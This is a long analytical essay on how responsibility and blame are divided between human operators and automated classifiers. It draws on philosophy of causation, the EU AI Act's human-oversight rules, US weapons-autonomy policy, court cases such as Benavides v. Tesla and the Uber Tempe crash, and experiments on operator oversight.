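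The last step, from a small causal share to little blame, may not follow. Douer and Meyer cite a large literature that treats causal responsibility as a condition for blame, but a condition for something need not determine how much of it there is. For example, people must reach a certain age to vote, but they don't get more votes as they grow older.

An inspector could also lower her own share by neglecting her job. Suppose she has a d′ of 2.3 and works with the weaker classifier, which has a d′ of 1. If she makes the best use of both her own inspection and the classifier's light, her share is 87 percent and she earns about 730 points per 1,000 parts. If she stops looking at the parts and copies the light, her share falls to zero, she earns about 260 points, and her error rate rises from 11 to 31 percent. If a small share meant little blame, she could escape blame for these mistakes by not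 looking.

The dairy operator is excused because he rightly followed the alert: doing so was the best policy given the evidence he had. An operator who follows a bad classifier out of laziness has the same causal share but doesn't have that excuse.

### Control and knowledge

For moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues require that a person could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the consequences. These are versions of control and knowledge, the two conditions philosophers have usually set since Aristotle. Many now understand control as the ability to recognize reasons for and against an action and to act on them. The inspector with the crossed wires lacked knowledge, as does the person in *Brute Luck and Responsibility* who flicks a light switch secretly wired to a bomb.

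Control is a condition for moral responsibility, but something can be a cause without it. A storm can sink a ship without controlling anything, and an operator can be a cause of an outcome without having control. This conflicts with Douer and colleagues' description of control as a necessary condition for causal responsibility.

The knowledge condition does not require certainty. In *What We Together Do* (1988), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines ten miners trapped together by rising water, equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing one floodgate would save all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing another would do the reverse. Closing a third would save nine wherever they are. A rescuer who can't find out where the men are should close the third gate, although she knows that closing one of the others would save everyone. Parfit holds that blame should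 depend on what a person had reason to believe, not on what later proved true, so an unreasonable belief is no excuse.

An inspector who follows a red light is often in the rescuer's position. She meets both conditions, since she could have accepted the part and knows that some red lights are wrong. But she had no way to tell that this light was wrong, so if it was the best evidence she had, she deserves no blame.

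The operator may have less control than her job description suggests. If she has only two seconds to overrule the machine and no evidence of her own, she can press the button but has little opportunity to act on reasons for or against doing so.

An inspector who overrules the light knows that it is evidence against her decision, so she needs strong enough evidence of her own. If she accepts a flagged part only because she dislikes taking advice from a machine, she has acted badly even if the part turns out to be sound. There is then no harm to blame her for, but a manager would still have reason to worry about her next decision.

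The inspector who approves verdicts without looking may truthfully say that she had no idea anything was wrong with the part, but she didn't know because she didn't look. Philosophers trace responsibility in such cases back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver who can't control his car at the moment of the crash is still responsible for it because he chose how much to drink.

Whether the inspector's neglect caused the loss also depends on how well she can tell intact parts from defective ones by eye. An inspector with a d′ of 2.3 who looked carefully would save about 62 percent of the intact parts that the better classifier wrongly flags, but one with a d′ of 1 would save only about 7 percent. In the second case, the factory's decision to employ an inspector might also be questionable, because looking carefully helps so little.

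### Is there a fixed amount of responsibility?

Suppose the inspector didn't look and the supplier had also lied about the classifier's accuracy. In 1985 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected to treating responsibility as a pie, in which more people means smaller slices. Alex Kaiserman, who later named this the "pie fallacy", argues that a person's responsibility depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and how the two are connected. On his view, blaming the supplier more doesn't by itself leave less blame for the inspector.

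Other people can change those facts. If the supplier's false figures gave the inspector good reason to think that looking was pointless, she has a better excuse. If she never read the figures, the lie doesn't excuse her at all. She and the supplier can then both be fully blameworthy, meaning that neither's fault reduces the other's.

Dividing responsibility can also lead people to make bad decisions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit criticized what he called the share-of-the-total view. In *Dilemmas*, Carter illustrates this view with two friends who together save 100 lives and each claim credit for 50. Parfit tested the view with two rescue missions.

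In one case, it takes four people to save 100 trapped miners. You could join three others, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place, so the miners will be saved either way. On the share-of-the-total view, joining counts as saving 25 people, so you should join, even though the other ten would then die needlessly.

In the other mission, nobody can take your place, and all 100 people will die if you don't join. You could save 50 others by yourself. The view now implies that you should save the 50, because your share of the joint rescue is only 25. As a result, 50 people survive instead of 100. In both cases, your choice should depend on how many people would live or die because of it. The differences that individuals make need not add up to the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater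 who wins by two votes to one. Her victory depended on her and on each of the two judges who voted for her.

An inspector could make the same error with a classifier. Suppose she sees a red light, has no evidence of her own, and could check the part with a perfect gauge. The check would save an intact part about 18 percent of the time, and saving one is worth two points, so the check is worth about 0.35 points. If the time it takes is worth a quarter of a point, she should do it. But if she attributes half the loss of an intact part to the classifier, she will value the check at only about 0.18 points and skip it.

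### Causal proportions

Even if responsibility isn't a fixed total to be divided among those involved, a person who contributed more to a harm might still be more responsible for it. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Sara Bernstein calls this principle Proportionality. She finds it plausible but thinks it is very hard to say what "contributed more" means.

In Bernstein's main example, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same victim. In one version, either bullet would have killed him. In the other, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit him. If causing a death means doing enough to bring it about, each assassin contributes more in the first version, since one bullet was enough. If it means making a difference, each contributes more when the victim is hardy, since he would have survived if either assassin hadn't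 fired. She thinks the idea of causation alone doesn't determine which meaning we should use.

The same two structures occur in the factory, depending on whether it requires one vote or two to scrap a part. Philosophers disagree about how each case compares with one in which the inspector scraps the part alone.

| View | One vote is enough, and both vote to reject | Both votes are needed |
|---|---|---|
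| Zimmerman | No less responsible | No less responsible |
| Kaiserman | No less responsible | Less responsible |
| Chockler and Halpern | Half as responsible | No less responsible |

On Kaiserman's view, an inspector is less responsible when a second vote is needed. This is consistent with his rejection of the idea that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided among agents. He thinks she is less responsible because her action contributed less to causing the outcome, which would be equally true if the other vote came from a faulty switch that nobody could be blamed for.

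Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs also defend Proportionality in *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, measuring a contribution by how close it came to being sufficient for the outcome. In *Causation comes in degrees*, Demirtas (2022) defends the more basic idea that one thing can be more of a cause than another. Some philosophers call this an illusion, though people do seem to understand the question of which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution.

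Even a precise measure of contribution can be irrelevant to blame. Bernstein imagines a weapon that launches when two soldiers each press a button. One soldier uses a finger and the other dances on the button. The dancer transfers more energy, but nobody would think the dancer more responsible. Douer and Meyer's measure in bits has a similar weakness, as the example of the coin-tossing inspector showed.

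Proportionality also makes responsibility partly a matter of luck. The assassins can't control how hardy their victim is, and the inspector can't control which classifier the factory buys. If the factory replaces the weaker classifier with the better one, the share of an ideal inspector with a d′ of 1 falls from 69 to 12 percent, even though she looks at the parts just as carefully as before. Bernstein accepts that luck can affect how responsible we are for what happens, but it would be strange if the purchase made the inspector's carelessness less serious.

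In most of the arrangements in earlier sections, the classifier only advises. Kaiserman describes a comparable case in which someone diverts a runaway trolley away from ten people and it kills one person instead. Her responsibility for the death doesn't depend on whether the trolley broke loose by accident or a murderer sent it, knowing what she would do, because she acted on the same reason either way. If a hypnotist had made her pull the lever, however, she would not have acted on a reason.

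An inspector who treats a red light as evidence is like the person who diverts the trolley. She is responsible for her choice even though one of her reasons came from a machine, but she may deserve no blame because the choice was right. An inspector who has clicked "Reject" under thousands of red lights, too fast to think, may be somewhat closer to the hypnotized person.

### Dividing the bill

Compensation does have a fixed total. If an operator and a sensor supplier both carelessly ruin a tank of milk worth 5,040 shekels, the dairy has lost 5,040 shekels, and their payments should add up to that amount. Douer and Meyer suggest using measures of contribution in comparative negligence, the legal doctrine that divides damages among the parties.

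Dividing compensation between the parties doesn't show that each is only partly to blame. Two people who commit a robbery together may each have to repay half the money, but neither one's punishment should be halved because the other took part. A fair division of compensation may also depend on facts that have little to do with causation, such as how badly each party behaved and who profited from the system.

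### The responsibility gap

A classifier can cause harm but cannot deserve blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. The makers of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and a user who ignores the instructions takes responsibility for the result. If a machine keeps changing its own rules through experience, its maker and user may both be unable to predict its behaviour. On Matthias's view, nobody then has enough control to be responsible for the harm it does.

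In a related argument from 2007, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets. The commanding officer did not choose the target and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

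Neither argument applies easily to the factory's classifier, because its rules are fixed. The manager knows that it wrongly flags 12.5 percent of intact parts and can decide whether to accept that. If she chose a reasonable policy, a wrongly scrapped part is a foreseeable result of it. Nobody is to blame for that result, and nobody seems to deserve blame, so there is no gap. A gap is more likely if the supplier retrains the classifier every night and its error rates change without anyone noticing. Even then, someone decided to install the updates without testing them and may be to blame.

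Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that we hold one another responsible in several ways, such as judging someone's character, asking for reasons or demanding amends, and that some of these remain possible when others don't. A supplier that could not have predicted an error can still explain what went wrong and repair it. This seems to describe correctly what people can do after an accident. But someone who believes in the gap could reply that these are duties to respond to a harm, and that still nobody deserves blame for causing it.

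John Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and argues that we should welcome some of them. These arise in tragic choices, where every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients can deceive herself that the choice is easy, make it and live with the guilt, or pass it to another person, who then has the same burden. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare everyone some of that burden.

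This is a reason to accept a gap only where the choice is tragic, and sorting machine parts involves no tragic choice. Even in the hospital, someone must decide how the machine weighs a patient's age against her chance of survival. That person makes the tragic choice in advance for many patients, though it may be easier to bear before the patients are identified.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has drawn attention to the danger that the human nearest to a failure will take too much of the blame. This is the opposite of the responsibility gap that others fear, in which nobody takes the blame. Elish calls the problem a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind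 it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only whether the control system had ordered the valve to close, not whether it had closed. The operators believed it had closed and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. This was a serious mistake, but the panel's designers had made it much easier to make. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over a task that automation had left them little chance to practice.

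Douer and Meyer suggest that their measures could help protect people in this position by showing how little they contributed. That works only if the system's faults lower the operator's share, and some faults raise it. The mismatched classifier, for example, leaves the inspector with a much larger share and more mistakes. The supplier's bad setting causes both, but assigning blame by human share would put more of it on the inspector.

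We can also call someone a crumple zone too readily. An operator who could easily have prevented a harm and didn't bother is not absorbing anyone else's blame, however badly the company behaved. Before we say that an operator takes too much blame, we need to know how much she deserves, which depends on her control and knowledge.

### Where the classifier's part goes

If the inspector has 12 percent of the decision, it doesn't follow that someone else must answer for the other 88. That inference is the pie fallacy again. When lightning and a careless camper together start a forest fire, nobody has to answer for the lightning's part. The people behind a classifier are responsible for what they did, and there may be no further responsibility to assign.

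The classifier's designers are mainly responsible for its sensitivity and for what they told customers about it. They may be to blame if they tested it on the wrong kind of parts or hid its error rates. Mistakes alone don't make them blameworthy, since every affordable classifier may make some.

Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss. That person may work for the supplier or the factory, and may never see a part. Their effect on any one decision can be tiny. If a bank adjusts its fraud classifier so that it wrongly delays one more payment in 1,000, few customers will notice, but it will wrongly delay 10,000 more payments in a year with ten million. Parfit argued that people should not ignore very small effects on large numbers of others. Shrader-Frechette (1987) disputes his arguments but agrees with that conclusion, and mentions people who suffered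 slight, supposedly imperceptible harm from the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak.

The designer or threshold-setter might reply that the inspector made the final choice. Blomberg describes a doctrine in Anglo-American criminal law that supports this kind of reply. Suppose an informer reveals a murderer's identity to a man who loved the victim, hoping he will take revenge, and the man kills the murderer. The law does not treat the informer as responsible for the killing, because the avenger acted freely and intentionally. An inspector who follows a wrong red light also acts freely, but she doesn't intend to scrap a sound part. She does what the designers expected a sensible person to do with their classifier, so her choice gives them little excuse. They would have a better excuse if she had switched the light off or used the classifier for parts it was never meant to sort.

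The employer chose to buy the system and decided how much time, training and authority the inspector would get. It is less clear whether a company can deserve blame as a company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long dispute between philosophers who think groups can be blameworthy and those who think only their members can. Parfit takes the second view, arguing that people who are each blameless can't deserve blame together.

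The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after setting out with its bow doors open, and nearly 200 people died. An inquiry found failures throughout the company, and ferries had sailed with open doors before. The prosecution of senior employees nevertheless failed, partly because poor communication within the company made it hard to prove that they knew of the danger. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the case to argue for holding organizations responsible in their own right. Kaiserman suggests looking instead at the people who could have improved the company's procedures earlier and didn't. A bank where nobody knows the error rate of its fraud classifier would raise the same question.

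### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an automated system, neither of which requires measuring shares. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human parts, to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

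Suppose an inspector always follows the better, matched classifier, and a quality manager knows its error rates, can change its threshold and accepts that she must answer for its mistakes. The inspector's share is zero, but the arrangement meets both conditions because the classifier responds to defects, its threshold reflects what the factory has at stake, and its mistakes trace back to the manager. If the inspector tosses a coin instead, her share is 100 percent, but the system fails the tracking condition because its decisions no longer depend on defects. The mismatched classifier also does badly on tracking, because its threshold reflects the supplier's fear of complaints rather than the factory's costs.

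The conditions suit how responsibility often works in organizations, where the person with the most control over a decision may have made her contribution months earlier. When a factory names a person to look after the classifier, it gives her a role responsibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls prospective responsibility. Because she has this responsibility before anything goes wrong, it is easier to decide afterwards whether she failed.

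The tracking condition is harder to apply when the people involved want different things. A supplier, a factory and its customers may each prefer a different threshold, and a classifier that responds to one party's reasons won't respond to another's. The tracing condition can also be abused. A company could train a junior employee to recite the error rates, have her sign a statement accepting responsibility, and give her no power to change anything. She would understand the system and know that others will blame her for it, so on a careless reading she would meet the condition, even though she would be a moral crumple zone. The condition must therefore require real authority over the system. Even then it doesn't produce percentages, so a court dividing a loss between her and the supplier would need another rule.

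## Who answers for the decision in rules and courts

The European Union's AI Act comes close to writing the tracing condition into law. It has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Suppose an employer uses a classifier that marks each applicant "suitable" or "unsuitable", and a recruiter accepts or overrules each verdict.

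Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider, the company that develops the classifier, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The recruiter must be able to understand what the classifier can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware that she may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse any verdict, and stop the system. Article 26, as the Commission publishes it, requires the deployer, here the employer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The employer must also monitor the classifier, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the classifier presents a risk.

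Neither article gives the recruiter a duty of her own, and she answers only to her employer, under her contract. If she accepts every verdict without checking it, the authorities can fine her employer for choosing or training her badly, or the provider if its design made oversight impossible. The fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

These duties do not apply yet because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the rules will not cover many classifiers. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial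 intelligence* (2026), AI that only assists users or optimizes performance will not automatically count as high-risk if its failure endangers nobody's health or safety. That probably exempts a classifier for harmless machine parts. The list of high-risk uses also makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for the police and border control. Because both reviewers look at the same pair of similar faces, they will often make the same mistake. They would therefore both confirm more false matches than the one in a hundred expected if each wrongly confirmed one in ten and their mistakes were unrelated. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites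 a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to over-relying on automation as people working alone.

European data-protection law makes the operator's actual influence legally relevant, because it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee sign the loan refusal. A low human share in the bank's records would be some evidence that it drew strongly on the score, but not proof, because the employee's own evidence might have supported the same decision.

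### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify which levels are appropriate. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and obey the law of war.

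None of this requires a person to approve each target. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The human judgment comes in the decision to authorize force, before anyone deploys the weapon. The commander who makes that decision is like the manager who sets a classifier's threshold, because each makes one choice that affects many later ones they will not see.

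Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Douer and Meyer described local defence, such as protecting bases and ships, as the only use of supervised autonomous weapons that the 2012 version of the directive permitted. The current version exempts local defence against objects such as incoming missiles from the senior review, and officials can approve other uses.

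A bill that Senator Coons's office (2026) published in June would write the phrase about human judgment into law and also require "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The two requirements may conflict. If "continuous" means that someone must watch every engagement, a weapon that loses radio contact after launch couldn't comply, even if a commander had judged the launch carefully.

In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on a similar principle, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent's wording would allow a general to approve an operation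 and then leave machines to choose every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

### A duty without influence

Douer and Meyer call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading, because a person can perform a major function in a system and still have little effect on what it does. For example, a factory could meet every requirement of Article 14, which concerns what the inspector is able to do. But if she has a d′ of 1 and works with the better classifier, her evidence would justify overruling only 1.6 percent of its verdicts.

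Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. In his view, the policies also make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, since officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight.

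The laboratory results fit Green's criticism better than Douer and Meyer's. The students with weak eyesight had a lot of influence when they worked with the better classifier, but their influence made the results worse, so a rule that only guaranteed influence would not have helped.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a person may catch rare failures, which barely affect a long-run average. Suppose an inspector follows every light from the better classifier and earns 700 points a day on 1,000 parts. One day in a thousand, a technician crosses the wires, and following the lights would lose the factory 1,100 points. If the inspector notices after 50 parts and stops the line, she prevents nearly all of that loss, but her share of the decisions over the thousand days is still practically zero.

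To notice the fault, she has to keep forming her own impressions of the parts. With a d′ of 1, her impressions would match about 32 of 50 lights on a normal day and 18 on the day with the crossed wires. The difference is clear if she keeps count, but she has little reason to in her ordinary work because she does almost as well by copying the lights. The factory could detect this fault more reliably by sending through a few parts whose condition it knew. A human inspector is more useful for problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a delivery of parts made from the wrong metal.

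Another reply is that a court or a customer can question a person, but an inspector who followed a red light can only answer that red lights are usually right. It makes more sense to question the person who set the threshold, who can explain why the factory accepts so many false alarms.

An operator can also stop the system. This is useful in a factory, where halting the line does little harm and she has time to think. It is less useful in a missile-defence system under attack, where stopping may be as dangerous as continuing. A stop button also gives her no real power if her manager punishes her for pressing it.

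### How the law divides a loss

A regulator can fine a company for poor oversight even if nobody has been harmed, while a court hearing a claim for damages decides who pays for a loss that has already happened. Douer and Meyer explain that tort law, which covers compensation for civil wrongs, generally follows an all-or-nothing rule. If the claimant shows a more than 50 percent probability that the defendant caused the harm, the court awards the whole loss. Otherwise, it awards nothing.

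Under comparative fault, each party bears a percentage of the loss, so a court can be certain that both parties caused a harm and still assign 30 percent to one of them. Douer and Meyer describe the division as proportional to each party's contribution to the outcome. In practice, juries also consider how careless each party was, so a court could not simply use the human operator's share of the contribution as the operator's share of fault.

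Suppose a cracked part breaks and costs a customer $100,000. A jury assigns 10 percent of the fault to the customer for overloading the part, 30 percent to the factory for its inspector's carelessness, and 60 percent to the classifier's supplier. The customer is entitled to $90,000. If liability is "several", the factory owes $30,000 and the supplier $60,000, and if the supplier is bankrupt, the customer gets only $30,000. If liability is "joint and several", the customer can collect the full $90,000 from the factory, which must then try to recover $60,000 from the supplier. The rule determines who bears the risk that a defendant can't pay, and it can matter more than the percentages. Some American states also deny compensation to a claimant who bears more than half of the fault.

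A victim can also claim under strict product liability, which requires proof that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not damage to business property, such as a dairy's ruined milk. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

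The directive also makes a manufacturer liable to the victim for the full damage when its defective product and another person's act cause the harm together. The manufacturer of a defective medical classifier therefore couldn't reduce a patient's compensation by pointing to the doctor who followed it, though it might recover some of the money from the hospital. The patient would still have to prove a defect, and a single wrong verdict may not be enough, because even a classifier as accurate as people can reasonably expect makes some mistakes.

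In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. The directive would have done little for people harmed by an advisory classifier, because its preamble excluded cases in which a person had acted on an AI's advice, on the grounds that the harm could then be traced to a human act. But if that person acted reasonably, tracing the harm to them leaves the victim with nobody at fault to sue.

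### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known recent verdict dividing fault between a person and an automated system arose from a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged when he bent down to look for his dropped phone. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

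Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver who sued had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the victims in the Benavides case were bystanders. This matters because a driver who sues may lose compensation because of his own fault, but the bystanders were not responsible for McGee's fault.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims but let the jury consider defective design and failure to warn. McGee had conceded that he was driving unsafely, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025). The judge held that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

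In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share under the verdict (The Express Tribune, 2025), but he had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, which would have let the victims seek much more of the $129 million from Tesla.

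The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's own conduct, so the court did not reduce them for McGee's fault. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, nearly twice the victims' total compensatory damages, though it bears a third of the responsibility. The company has argued that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The total would fall to about $170 million if the cap applies to Tesla's own $42.6 million share of compensatory damages, but would stay the same if it applies to the full $129 million.

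Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The victims' side told the appeals court that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla asked the same court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

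If the jury believed that Tesla had misled McGee, its verdict is easy to defend. A driver who has good reason to overestimate a system is less to blame for relying on it, but that hardly excuses him for looking away from the road at 62 miles per hour. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the result should warn Tesla that blaming the driver may not persuade juries. This jury did assign the driver two thirds of the blame, but it rejected the argument that his fault left none for the company.

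### The Uber safety driver

In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez at the wheel to take over if necessary. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Vasquez had repeatedly looked down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it restarted its prediction of her path. Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking and reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Federal investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

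Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Some commentators consider Vasquez a moral crumple zone. But she had a clear duty to watch the road and was able to do it, so she deserved some blame. Charging her alone is harder to justify. A criminal court doesn't divide a fixed amount of guilt between defendants, so charging her was no reason to spare the people who designed the test programme. It may have been much easier to prove what one driver did in the last few seconds than who in a large company had known enough to prevent the crash.

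These cases can teach only a limited amount about yes/no classifiers, because driving systems work differently. The car acts by itself and the driver supervises, and in the laboratory people contributed less in that role than when automation only advised them. The driver has to notice within seconds that the car is failing to brake, whereas a classifier's user receives a verdict to accept or reject. The situation also changes with every action, but the ResQu model assumes fixed probabilities and leaves out time. Uber's software contained a classifier, but Vasquez had no role in confirming its classification of Herzberg as a bicycle. McGee's 67 percent is therefore a jury's judgement of fault, and nobody could check it by calculating his human share.

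### Cases about classifiers

A lawsuit over hiring software is closer to the factory case. Derek Mobley says that more than 100 employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him, and that the tools discriminated by age, race and disability. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in the decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated, but they show that a supplier may have to defend its classifier in court even if an employer makes the final choice.

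Robert Williams's case against the city of Detroit concerned the police who used face-recognition software. They arrested him in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after the software matched a blurry still from a shop's security video to his old driving-licence photo. A detective had put the photo in a line-up and shown it to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had seen only the video, not the theft itself. The city settled in 2024 for $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a face-recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

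The ban on such line-ups is the more interesting part of the settlement. The detective seemed to have two pieces of evidence, the match and the contractor's choice. But the software had searched a large collection of photos for someone who looked like the thief, so a person comparing faces was likely to pick him even if he was innocent. The second opinion repeated the first one's mistake. (A face search returns a list of candidates, not a yes or a no, but a detective who follows up the top candidate treats it much like an alarm.)

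### Telling people that they are responsible

A simple way for an employer to try to improve oversight is to tell operators that they are responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues tested this with 93 participants, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants selected the best five. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover these errors only by opening more detailed pages.

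A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors, so participants should check the ratings. A third group read that data-protection law required them to check, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
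|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Visits to the most detailed applicant pages, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right choices out of five, first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Right choices out of five, second job | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The third group felt more responsible but did not check significantly more than the control group. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. Neither message significantly improved the choices, although the people who read the warning rated their own decisions more highly.

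Responsibility may still affect checking despite this result. With about 30 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from four fewer page visits to eight more, and eight more would have doubled the control group's figure. All the groups also chose so well that they had little room to improve. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier flight simulations in which making people responsible for their accuracy did reduce over-reliance. They suggest that holding people responsible for how they decide works better than holding them responsible for the outcome. But their third group expected to explain its reasoning, which is close to the kind of responsibility they suggest works better.

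### Changing the arrangement

Another remedy is to have the operator judge each case before she sees the classifier's verdict. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had worked this way. It also gives investigators a record of the operator's own impression, which a normal log lacks and which they need to apply the measures of responsibility for a single past decision. Comparing her first and final answers shows how often the classifier changed her mind, so investigators don't have to infer its influence from how often the two agree.

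Judging every case first takes time and may not improve the decisions. People in an earlier experiment tended to stick with their first choice, and the students with weak eyesight already gave the better classifier too little weight. A factory could instead hide the light for a random sample of parts and later measure those parts properly. This would show how good each inspector's eyesight is and whether her mistakes coincide with the classifier's, which matters for deciding whether she should overrule it at all.

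Disclosing error rates could help operators more than a general warning, because they could judge how careful to be. The useful figures are the two predictive values, which are how often a red light is right and how often a green one is. These depend on how common defects are, so a supplier can't print them once in a manual. The factory has to calculate them from its own cases and update them. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest planting deliberate errors and pointing out the ones that people miss. This would give operators practice with failures they rarely see, but someone would have to remove the planted errors before they did any harm.

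The organization that uses a classifier could also have to answer for the classifier's threshold. The mismatched classifier, which shows red for almost every defective part and for most intact ones, illustrates why. The following results per 1,000 parts are new calculations for the ideal inspector with a d′ of 1.

| | Matched threshold | Mismatched threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts she ships | 49 | 71 |
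| Of these, parts that had a red light | 2 or 3 | 70 |

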